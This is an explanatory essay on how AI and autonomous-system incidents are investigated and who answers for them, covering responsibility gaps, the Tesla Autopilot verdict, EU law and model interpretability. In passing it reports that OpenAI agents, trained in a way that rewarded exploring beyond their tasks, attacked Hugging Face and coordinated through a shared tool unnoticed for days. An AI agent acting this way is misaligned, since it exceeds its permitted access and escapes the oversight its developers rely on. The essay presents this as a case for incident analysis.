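In 2025, Ezell and colleagues proposed a framework for investigating incidents involving software agents, modelled on those used in aviation and other safety-critical industries. They divide the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors are choices made in building the agent, such as its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors are the conditions it operates in, including its task, its tools and the information it receives. Cognitive errors are failures in how it observes, understands, decides or acts. The term "cognitive error" comes from the study of human error and does not imply that the agent has a mind like a person's.

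Each group requires different evidence. Applied to the Hugging Face incident, the framework gives roughly the following picture.

| Kind of cause | Example from the incident | Evidence needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training that rewarded agents for exploring beyond their tasks | Training records and access to the model |
| Contextual factor | Impossible tasks, and a shared tool that let agents exchange messages | Task instructions and information about the tools |
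| Cognitive error | The mistaken assumption that a scorer would read the transcripts | Activity logs, including reasoning traces |

Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents usually lack this evidence. Companies contribute to them voluntarily and seldom include sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. The framework therefore recommends what an incident report should contain and what developers should keep in case investigators ask for it. These recommendations are separate from any legal duty to keep records.

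*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research, most of them built on language models. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. An investigator usually needs to know what an agent did on one occasion, and the code shows only what it could do. Some developers may keep traces that they don't publish, so the survey cannot show how many could produce them after an incident.

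In the Hugging Face case, outsiders checked the contextual factors and the cognitive error, but not the system factor. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. It was OpenAI that found training had rewarded the behaviour, after searching its past training runs and discovering that agents' probing of systems beyond their tasks had increased during one of them. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

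## Who answers when nobody can say why the machine acted

Courts often have to decide who should answer for an accident before anyone fully understands its cause, and even finding the cause does not settle that question. People use the word "accountability" for at least four things an injured person might want, and each requires different evidence.

### Four meanings of accountability

Suppose a delivery robot turns sharply on a pavement and breaks a pedestrian's ankle. Nobody can say why the neural network steering it made it turn.

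| What the pedestrian may want | The question | Does the answer require an explanation of the turn? |
|---|---|---|
| The cause | What has to change so that this does not happen again? | Usually, at least in part |
| Reasons | Why did the robot turn, and why was it on a crowded pavement? | Yes for the turn, no for the pavement |
| Blame | Did somebody act wrongly? | Only if it shows what a person knew or could have done |
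| Payment | Who will pay for the harm? | Often not |

Engineers might prevent a repeat without finding out why the robot turned, for example by limiting it to a very low speed near people. But they would not know whether the same fault could cause a different failure, such as not stopping at a kerb.

Answerability is the duty and ability to give reasons for what a system did. The company can explain why it sent the robot onto crowded pavements, because people made that decision. If it does not know why the robot turned, it cannot give a faithful reason, and presenting a plausible guess as the cause would be an explanation error.

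Blame depends on what people did. A supervisor who knew that a robot had swerved twice that morning and left it running is at fault, whatever made it swerve. An explanation can still shift the blame, for instance by showing that a technician had fitted a sensor backwards. A law could also make the robot's owner compensate anyone it injures, even if nobody was at fault.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, when something goes wrong, people expect an account of what happened, and complex systems make it harder to determine who is responsible. But a company can pay a settlement without explaining what happened, or publish a thorough account of the cause without anyone accepting blame.

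### Matthias's responsibility gap

The best-known argument that a machine's action can leave nobody responsible comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine describes how it will behave. An operator who uses the machine accordingly accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine behaves differently.
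3. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on. Its maker can no longer predict what it will do, and its operator often cannot supervise it, because it works too fast or has information that she lacks.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.
5. People will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

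Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had adjusted their own program since installation. They learn by trial and error, so some errors are part of how they work.

The argument concerns prediction and control more than explanation. Neural networks matter to it because nobody can read what they have learned and check it in advance. Even if engineers worked out a week later why no lift came, the manufacturer would still have had no control over the event at the time. Conversely, an operator who watches a robot veer towards a child and has a stop button is responsible for pressing it, even if nobody ever explains why it veered.

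The third step applies fully only to machines that keep learning while in use. A network that stays fixed after training may be just as hard to interpret, but its maker can test the version that people will use.

### The decision to release the machine

Even if nobody controlled a particular action, people decided to build the machine and chose how to test it and where to use it. They can answer for those decisions. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly describe their dangers. He treats this as a separate point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell.

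A delivery company can answer for its decision to deploy robots without knowing why any single robot acted as it did, and that answer covers much of what an injured person would want to know. Suppose the company's tests found one injury in every 100,000 trips, and it then put 10,000 robots on the streets, each making 2,000 trips a year. That is 20 million trips, so the company should have expected about 200 injuries a year. It could not have known which trip would break a pedestrian's ankle, but when it chose to deploy the robots, it could have known that some trips would injure people.

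Matthias rejects statistics of this kind. He argues that knowing how many lifts perform well doesn't rule out errors, and so doesn't help to settle responsibility. This is the weakest part of his argument, because people regularly hold each other responsible for risks they know only as rates. A driver who speeds past a school every morning can't predict which day a child will step into the road, but people don't accept that as an excuse.

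Matthias's argument is stronger when the decision to release the machine was reasonable. If careful tests had found no injuries in ten million trips and the company had received no warnings, blaming it for the broken ankle might well be unjust. But an accident can be nobody's fault even when the machine does not learn. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame for the loss, and society bears it.

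The law can also require someone to pay for harm when nobody is to blame. Matthias says he will usually treat moral responsibility and legal liability together, but the law often separates them. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody was careless. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to show what the machine computed.

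### The moral crumple zone

Matthias feared that nobody could fairly be held responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame somebody anyway, and often the wrong person. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who protects the technology by absorbing the blame when a system fails, despite having had only limited control over it.

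One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The automatic system had the correct information and had used it to shut down the reactor, but the control room did not display it.

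Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the designers had left out the indicator, and the managers had ignored filters that kept clogging. Newspapers attributed the accident mainly to human error. The presidential commission described problems throughout the organisation but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

Elish and Matthias can both be right. Matthias claims that nobody can justly be blamed for certain actions, while Elish describes how people blame the nearest human anyway. Her cases illustrate this but do not show how often it happens. Calling an operator a moral crumple zone also requires establishing how much control the operator had, because otherwise the term would seem to fit every operator who takes blame.

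### The prosecution after the Tempe crash

Elish opened her article with the Uber crash in Tempe, when the safety driver had not been charged but still could be. In March 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case said she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash.

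The company therefore paid, and the operator took the criminal blame. This looks like a moral crumple zone, because the NTSB had found that Uber's poor safety culture, as well as the operator's inattention, contributed to the crash. But the operator had some control. She had been streaming a television show, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had time to respond, so charging her was not arbitrary. The stronger complaint is that nobody else faced charges.

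Criminal law may produce this imbalance without anyone intending it. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and phone records make it easier to prove one driver's carelessness than a company's weak supervision. The plea also ended the case before a jury could weigh the car's design against the driver's conduct.

Prosecutors charged the operator even though a good explanation of the car's behaviour was already available. The NTSB had published its reconstruction of what the car detected, to a tenth of a second.

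### The Tesla verdict

A jury held Tesla liable for a fatal crash although the experts had not agreed on why the car failed to brake. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit and raised the speed to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

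According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning of them and did not apply its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot aborted and displayed an alert, but the car gave no cause for the abort.

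Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought the car had malfunctioned. She could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed on its own, because the systems depended on each other in ways she could not see. Tesla replied that nothing had failed, because it had designed the emergency system to brake for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked vehicle.

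Judge Beth Bloom let the design-defect claim go to a jury anyway. Florida law has two tests for a defective design, and neither requires the plaintiffs to explain the machine's decision. The first is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. The second is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

The alleged defects were choices that people at Tesla made. The company let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and it did little to keep them attentive. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often got it back by pulling over, putting the car in park and driving on. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use.

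Alan Moore, another expert for the plaintiffs, said that the car should have told drivers why Autosteer, its steering feature, had switched off, and not merely that it was unavailable for the rest of the drive. This was one of the proposed remedies, and it helped the plaintiffs by giving an example of a safer design that Tesla could have chosen.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. About $43 million was Tesla's share of the compensation. The other $200 million, more than four fifths of the award, was punitive damages, meant to punish Tesla. Electrek (2026) reports Tesla's claim that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that means three times $43 million, the total would fall to about $172 million.

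Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla had argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (Stempel, Reuters, 2026). The company has taken the case to a federal appeals court, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the collision (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence of both defects and misleading claims about Autopilot (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

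If the verdict survives, it is strong evidence against a general gap in legal liability. Jurors could assign responsibility by judging the design and the warnings, without knowing which program had failed to brake. They also did not treat McGee as a complete crumple zone, though they assigned him most of the fault. That is understandable, since he admitted that he was not looking and that nothing had prevented him from stopping.

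Operators gain less from this. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, while the victim here was a bystander. Under most American states' rules, a driver as much at fault as McGee would collect nothing. Tesla could therefore owe nothing for a driver's death caused by the same design that could cost it $243 million when a bystander is killed.

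A single verdict is also weak evidence of how such cases usually end. Many similar suits had been dismissed or settled before trial, according to Fortune (2025), and Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer in this one.

### Not knowing and not telling

The plaintiffs nearly went to trial without the most important record of the Tesla crash, a file called a snapshot. The car packs its collision data into this file, which engineers can use to make a video of what the car detected and planned. According to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), the plaintiffs began asking for this material in May 2023. Tesla said it had searched under two identifiers, found nothing and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

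Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* (The Washington Post) that in October 2024 a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the snapshot in a copy of the car's Autopilot computer. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received it within moments of the crash. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

An organisation can fail to explain a machine's action because no record exists, because it hasn't found or read the record, or because it knows the reason and conceals it. All three cases look the same to people outside the organisation, but the remedy is better recorders if the record is missing, better searches if it is unread, and punishment if the organisation is concealing what it knows.

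The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had concealed the data. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, an engineering manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the copy in its central database. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that the failure to produce the data was intentional, but she ordered Tesla to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving it. Her finding does not establish that Tesla made an honest mistake.

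In the recovered video, the car detects a vehicle from about 170 feet and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, and plans a path through the parked truck. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds, so a warning at that point would have given a driver who was reaching for the floor very little time to react. The plaintiffs also claimed that the radar had detected the Tahoe from over 350 feet, nearly four seconds away, when a warning would have been much more useful.

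Both sides used the video at trial. Tesla's lawyer said it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and the plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn its driver. Like a software agent's logs, the video was good evidence of what the machine had detected and done, but it did not establish why the car had not braked.

OpenAI's agents wrote about their attack on Hugging Face in their reasoning traces for days before the company detected the attack. The company had the traces but had not read them. Answerability therefore requires someone to keep records, read them and report what they contain.

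A company can also produce a large volume of records without explaining what happened. Electrek reports that in a separate Tesla crash suit, the judge found that the company had handed over about 123,000 pages of "virtually useless" documents four days before a hearing. Like a 400-line planning log, they were of little help to the people who needed an account of the crash.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

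The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties that apply before anyone is hurt. Most of them concern "high-risk" systems, which include certain AI used in products and in fields such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. Three articles deal with explanation:

- Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation that uses it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe its accuracy, its limits and the known circumstances that could create risks.
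- Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.
- Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects her, if an organisation based it on the output of certain high-risk systems. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

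None of these articles requires a faithful account of what produced each action. Article 13 mentions information that helps explain the output, but only "where applicable". A developer could comply with Article 14 by clearly showing operators the system's limits and giving them a working stop button. The right in Article 86 belongs to the affected person, not the operator. It was written for decisions such as refusing a loan, and it excludes critical infrastructure.

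Many of the machines discussed so far fall outside these rules. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

The main duties are also not yet in force. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their field of use, and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from Articles 13 and 14, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

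The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and developers and users must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum would have been too short in the Tesla case, where the plaintiffs first asked for the crash data four years after the collision. The Act's rule on serious incidents could matter more. Until a developer has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that might affect a later inquiry into the cause. Moore objected on similar grounds to switching on the crashed Tesla's Autopilot computer, because doing so could have started a software update and put the snapshot at risk.

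### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Compensation comes under a different law. The new Product Liability Directive will cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly counts software as a product. A robot on sale before that date stays under the 1985 rules.

An injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier when she cannot see inside the machine:

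1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets.
2. If the company does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
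3. If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or its connection to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can rebut each presumption. The pedestrian with the broken ankle might argue that turning into people on an ordinary pavement is an obvious malfunction. If the court disagreed, she could ask for the robot's logs and test results. According to the directive's preamble, claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works, and that would include the robot's neural network.

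The disclosure rule does not mention intent, so a company that mislaid a crash file on its own servers could face the same presumption as one that hid it, although courts have yet to decide such cases. Plaintiffs would then not have to settle the question of intent, which Bloom could not resolve in their favour.

The directive's rules on compensation also conflict with Matthias's claim that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for some actions of a learning machine. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, and according to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A driver's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes a bystander, though the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the driver.

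Some of Matthias's gap remains. Unless a member state decides otherwise, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The directive also compensates only people, and only for certain losses, chiefly death, injury and damage to private property or data. A business whose database an agent deletes would have to rely on its contract or on other law. A presumption also lets a court award money without finding out why the machine acted, so a claimant may win without learning the reason.

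### Whether an attack can be lawful if nobody can explain the target

In war, the main legal question arises before any harm, when a commander decides whether to use a weapon. Two rules that bear on this decision do not mention explanation. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target. A related rule forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

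In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. He restates the problem as one of prediction, where the doubtful case is an attack whose outcome nobody can predict and whose compliance with the rules nobody can determine with acceptable reliability. On this view, a weapon whose target selection nobody can explain could be lawful if its users have good reason to expect it to hit only lawful targets.

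Test results could supply those grounds, but Boothby warns that a system may give right answers for wrong reasons and later apply the same reasoning with disastrous results. The targeting system in the earlier example did this when it picked the wrong buildings in a district where many held enemy fighters, so its record looked good until the unit moved. An explanation could therefore matter legally, even though the law does not require one, because it would show whether the tests are a good guide to the next attack.

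Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set higher thresholds for more dangerous uses. Commanders could then assume that a weapon issued to them is lawful within its stated limits. This places most of the legal burden on the review a state carries out before adopting a weapon. He says testers must have a complete list of the factors that can make the system fail and test for all of them. Complex systems are unlikely to meet that standard because, as Motley points out, nobody can test every combination of circumstances. Reviewers would therefore have to decide how incomplete a list to accept.

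People also make mistakes in choosing targets, but Boothby argues that others can identify, understand and learn from a person's errors, which may be impossible with an AI system. The difference is one of degree, because human actions can also go unexplained. Investigators never found out why the Lion Air captain did not mention the trim.

If an autonomous weapon kills civilians and nobody can explain why it chose its target, it may be hard to hold any individual responsible. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander who reasonably relied on an approved weapon has probably not committed one. Product liability claims may also fail. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a US appeals court rejected claims against the government and weapons manufacturers over an Iranian airliner that a US warship shot down in 1988. An unexplained killing of this kind comes closer to Matthias's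 gap than the Tesla case does. The state is still responsible under international law for violations by its armed forces, and Additional Protocol I requires its parties to pay compensation where the case demands it. But injured civilians usually have no court where they can claim that money themselves.

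## Whether trust should rest on explanations, testing or simpler models

An operator might not need an explanation for each action a machine takes if she had other good grounds for relying on it, such as a long test record, a model simple enough to understand, practice working with it, or a clear statement of when it fails. Researchers have defended all four, though much of the debate has been about medicine rather than cockpits or control rooms.

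### Tested reliability

Doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades, relying on evidence that patients get better, although nobody is sure why it works. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments about medical AI, quotes a similar defence of opaque models. It argues that doctors already make many decisions that nobody can fully explain, and that the results of careful tests are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them.

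A plausible theory can also do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they believed this would keep the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong, but until then any surgeon could have given a patient a clear reason for the operation.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to AI in health care and recommend thorough validation instead. According to *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of AI that advises clinicians, some researchers think health professionals care more about getting useful information from a trustworthy source than about how the source produced it, as long as someone has shown that it is accurate. With this approach, operators could also learn a tested error rate before a mission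 and wouldn't have to read anything during it.

However, a drug is the same substance in every hospital, whereas a model's accuracy can drop sharply when the patients or the equipment change, even in another hospital in the same city. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a 2018 study of a neural network that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network did very well at first but much worse on outside data. It had learned to recognise images from one X-ray machine, which an intensive care unit used mostly for high-risk patients.

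Testing exposed this fault, which is a good argument for testing in more hospitals. But the test showed only that accuracy had dropped. The researchers still had to find out what the network was using before they could fix it or tell which other hospitals were at risk.

### How many trials are enough

Testing for rare failures takes a large number of trials. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

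(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e^(−*np*), so *np* is about 3.0 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the statistical rule of three, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total.

Even a very long test record cannot rule out all risk. The delivery company in an earlier example found no injuries in ten million test trips. The rule of three still allows a rate of up to three injuries per ten million trips, so a fleet making 20 million trips a year could injure six people a year without contradicting the tests.

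The trials must also represent real use. If one trip in 100 takes place in fog, 30,000 representative trips include only about 300 in fog. Even if the system fails on none of those 300, its failure rate in fog could still be as high as about 1%. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 foggy trips would take about three million trips in all.

Repeated trials are also not always independent. A robot that drives along the same 100 streets 300 times each has made 30,000 trips, but if its failures come from map errors, the test is closer to 100 independent trials. Even if no trip failed, a failure rate of 3% on new streets would still be plausible.

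Software updates can make test results out of date. If a fleet makes 1,000 trips a day, testing a version over 30,000 trips takes a month, so engineers who update the software monthly replace each version just as they finish testing it. Motley's Brookings article warns that a system that learns may change so much that earlier tests no longer apply, and that continuous testing is slow and expensive. She adds that testing a machine on its own does not show how well it will perform with a person.

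Engineers can carry some evidence over to a new version if they can show that the update didn't change the relevant parts, which requires understanding how the system works. That understanding also reduces the testing needed. If a vehicle's braking rule depends only on whether each of two sensors reports an obstacle, engineers can check the rule completely by testing four combinations. They would still need thousands of trials to measure how often the sensors miss an obstacle.

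### Models that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should use interpretable models for such decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. One reason is that a separate explanation must sometimes differ from the model it explains. If a simple explanation matched the model in every case, engineers could use the explanation instead.

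Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, describes one of Rudin's examples, a photograph of a dog with two heat maps. One map shows a classifier's evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky, and the other shows its evidence that the animal is a transverse flute. The maps look much alike, so an operator who saw only the first could easily mistake it for proof that the classifier had recognised the dog for good reasons.

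A readable model can also reveal a fault that more testing would miss. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of interpretable methods in medicine, cites work by Caruana and colleagues on predicting which pneumonia patients are likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate model, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed intensive care could have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive. Further tests on the same records would have confirmed the low rating, but a doctor who could read the model would probably have questioned it.

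*No silver bullet* objects that people cannot reliably extract a correct and concise explanation even from a simple model such as a decision tree. Suppose a vehicle's decision tree first checks whether it is raining. In rain, the vehicle brakes if the radar reports an obstacle. In dry weather, it brakes if either the radar or the camera reports one. If the radar reports an obstacle on a dry day, an operator who follows the tree reads "dry, radar reports obstacle, brake". She may conclude that the dry weather mattered, although the vehicle would have braked for the same radar report in rain.

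The paper's remedy is to have a program find the conditions that matter, which it can do very efficiently for decision trees. Engineers can prove such an explanation correct, which they usually can't do with a heat map, so much of Rudin's case survives this objection. But the objection does mean that a readable model may need an explanation too, and one could have helped the participants in the robot rules experiment.

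Operators also need to know that the model exists, unlike the Lion Air pilots, whose manuals did not mention MCAS.

### Whether simpler models are less accurate

Motley writes that developers currently have to trade accuracy against explainability, because complex algorithms capture more of what they model but are harder to explain. She cites no comparison of models to support this. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, doubts that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box, and says most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. If so, those people don't know how much accuracy they would lose by using one.

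One argument for Rudin's side is the Rashomon effect, which means that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and some of them may be simple. *Model interpretability enhances domain generalization in the case of textual complexity modeling* reports that interpretable models for judging how complex a text is performed better on new kinds of text. That result matters for operators because their machines also meet conditions missing from the training data, but judging text has little in common with driving.

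This evidence mostly concerns words or patient records, where each input already means something to a reader. A camera supplies pixels, and an operator learns almost nothing from a rule about the brightness of one pixel. Rudin's paper lists computer vision among the fields where interpretable models "could potentially" replace opaque ones, which is a claim about what engineers might achieve. Wood describes the AlphaDogfight Trials, an air combat competition in which AI pilots reliably outperformed humans in several respects. The AI pilots were almost certainly opaque in part, so opaque systems can be very good at control. But the trials compared them only with human pilots, so the results cannot show how much accuracy a readable controller would have lost.

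Engineers can also make only part of a system readable. A vehicle might use a neural network to detect obstacles and a short rule to decide when to brake. Its operator could then predict how the vehicle would respond to a detection, though not whether it would detect a particular pedestrian. This would still be useful, since an engineer who had read the rule that made the Tempe test car discard a pedestrian's earlier positions could have seen the danger without understanding the classifier.

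*Stop comparing spells* considers the hard case in which an opaque model really is more accurate than a readable one. In its hypothetical example, the readable model detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests and the opaque one 85%. The paper argues that such gaps often reflect too little investment in interpretable models. That may be true in general, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to choose between the two today.

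The choice between an opaque system and an interpretable one also depends on how well operators can correct the interpretable system's errors. Suppose the opaque system is right in 95 of 100 cases and the interpretable one in 90. An operator who accepts every answer does better with the opaque system. If she can read the interpretable model well enough to correct some of its ten errors, she has to correct more than five to do better than she would with the opaque system. If reading the model also leads her to overrule two right answers, she has to correct more than seven. To settle the choice, researchers would have to measure how often real operators correct errors and how often they overrule right answers.

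### Explanations for engineers and practice for operators

Wood accepts that explanations help people design military AI and find its faults, but he doubts that they help much in combat. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, seeks out radar emissions, and the person who launches it mainly needs to know when it will work and when it won't.

Wood's argument about weapons with opaque AI depends on how closely people supervise them. If a weapon operates unsupervised, nobody can read its explanations during the mission. An explanation given beforehand would have to cover everything the weapon might meet, so it would be either incomplete or too long to use. If a person can approve or override each action, she may have only seconds to do so, and an explanation short enough to read in that time may leave out the factor behind a mistake.

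Wood would rather give each system a handler who has trained with it, as armies do with combat dogs. A handler cannot read a dog's mind but can predict its behaviour much better than an animal psychologist who has never met it. Wood can distinguish six ways his own dog sniffs, including a faster and more frantic sniff when it knows food is near. He points out that a stranger given this explanation would have to ask, "Faster and more frantic than what?"

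He also worries that explanations could weaken this kind of training. Commanders might assume that anyone who can read the explanations can supervise the system, or that a person trained on one system can switch to another. Explainability would then become a "check box" for approving a weapon that nobody knows how to handle.

Wood's main historical case is the Iranian airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. He attributes the mistake to poor cooperation between people and machines, citing the crew's overconfidence in their combat system and its poor interface. He argues that a more explainable system would not have addressed these problems. But a poor interface is one way an explanation can fail, so the case supports training without showing that explanations were irrelevant.

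Practice with a system has the same statistical limit as testing. A handler who has watched it complete 300 missions without a mistake can rule out only a failure rate above about 1%. She may also stop watching closely, as the safety driver in Tempe did. And unlike a dog, the system can change overnight through a software update, which can make her experience with it misleading.

Wood could answer part of this by having trainers stage failures, so handlers learn what the system does when it goes wrong. He expects developers to search hard for such failures, and he limits his argument to systems that don't learn during missions. However, he argues by analogy and has no experiment comparing trained handlers with operators who receive explanations. He also concedes that knowing a weapon's reasons might help soldiers learn its limits faster, which would make explanations useful during training.

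Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, argue in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* that armed forces need to know what happens inside the AI they buy. Companies often keep their methods secret to protect their commercial advantage, so Lindelauf and Meerveld suggest contracts that keep a system closed to the general market but let trusted government partners open and audit it.

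They give the example of some planning software that learns users' preferences with a statistical method that assumes small changes in conditions lead to small changes in results. In war, conditions can change abruptly. An auditor who finds this assumption can test the software on sudden changes. A buyer who sees only a successful demonstration might never think to do that.

This proposal is compatible with Wood's because the people who examine the system's inner workings are mostly experts working before deployment. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on a talk by Ghassemi, similarly recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. Lindelauf and Meerveld differ from Wood mainly over operators and commanders. They treat what kind of explanation these people need as an open research question, whereas Wood expects explanations to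 add little for them.

Their observation that explanations of object-detection systems often get worse when the data change supports Wood's caution. This can happen, for instance, when a system operates in conditions that were not in its training data. The detector is also likely to make more mistakes then, so operators may get the least reliable explanations when they most need good ones.

### Tracing the causes of a simulated crash

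Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, developed a kind of explanation that suits engineers. They studied a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. To explain a crash, their method removes some of the obstacles, reruns the simulation and checks whether the same crash happens. The explanation is a set of obstacles that together reproduce the crash, none of which can be left out.

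For example, a car might swerve around one obstacle and hit another. Neither obstacle alone would cause the crash, so the explanation contains both. The method ignores obstacles that the car's sensor never picked up. It also requires the car to hit the same obstacle as before, because removing one obstacle may make the car crash somewhere else.

Checking every combination guarantees the smallest explanation, but the number of combinations doubles with each obstacle the car observed. Elimelech and colleagues therefore tried a faster search. It first runs the simulation with random sets of obstacles removed and gives each obstacle a responsibility score. An obstacle scores 1 if removing it alone prevents the crash, and ½ if one other obstacle must be removed with it. The search then adds obstacles to an empty track, starting with the highest scores, until the crash happens again. Finally, it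 tries to shrink the set.

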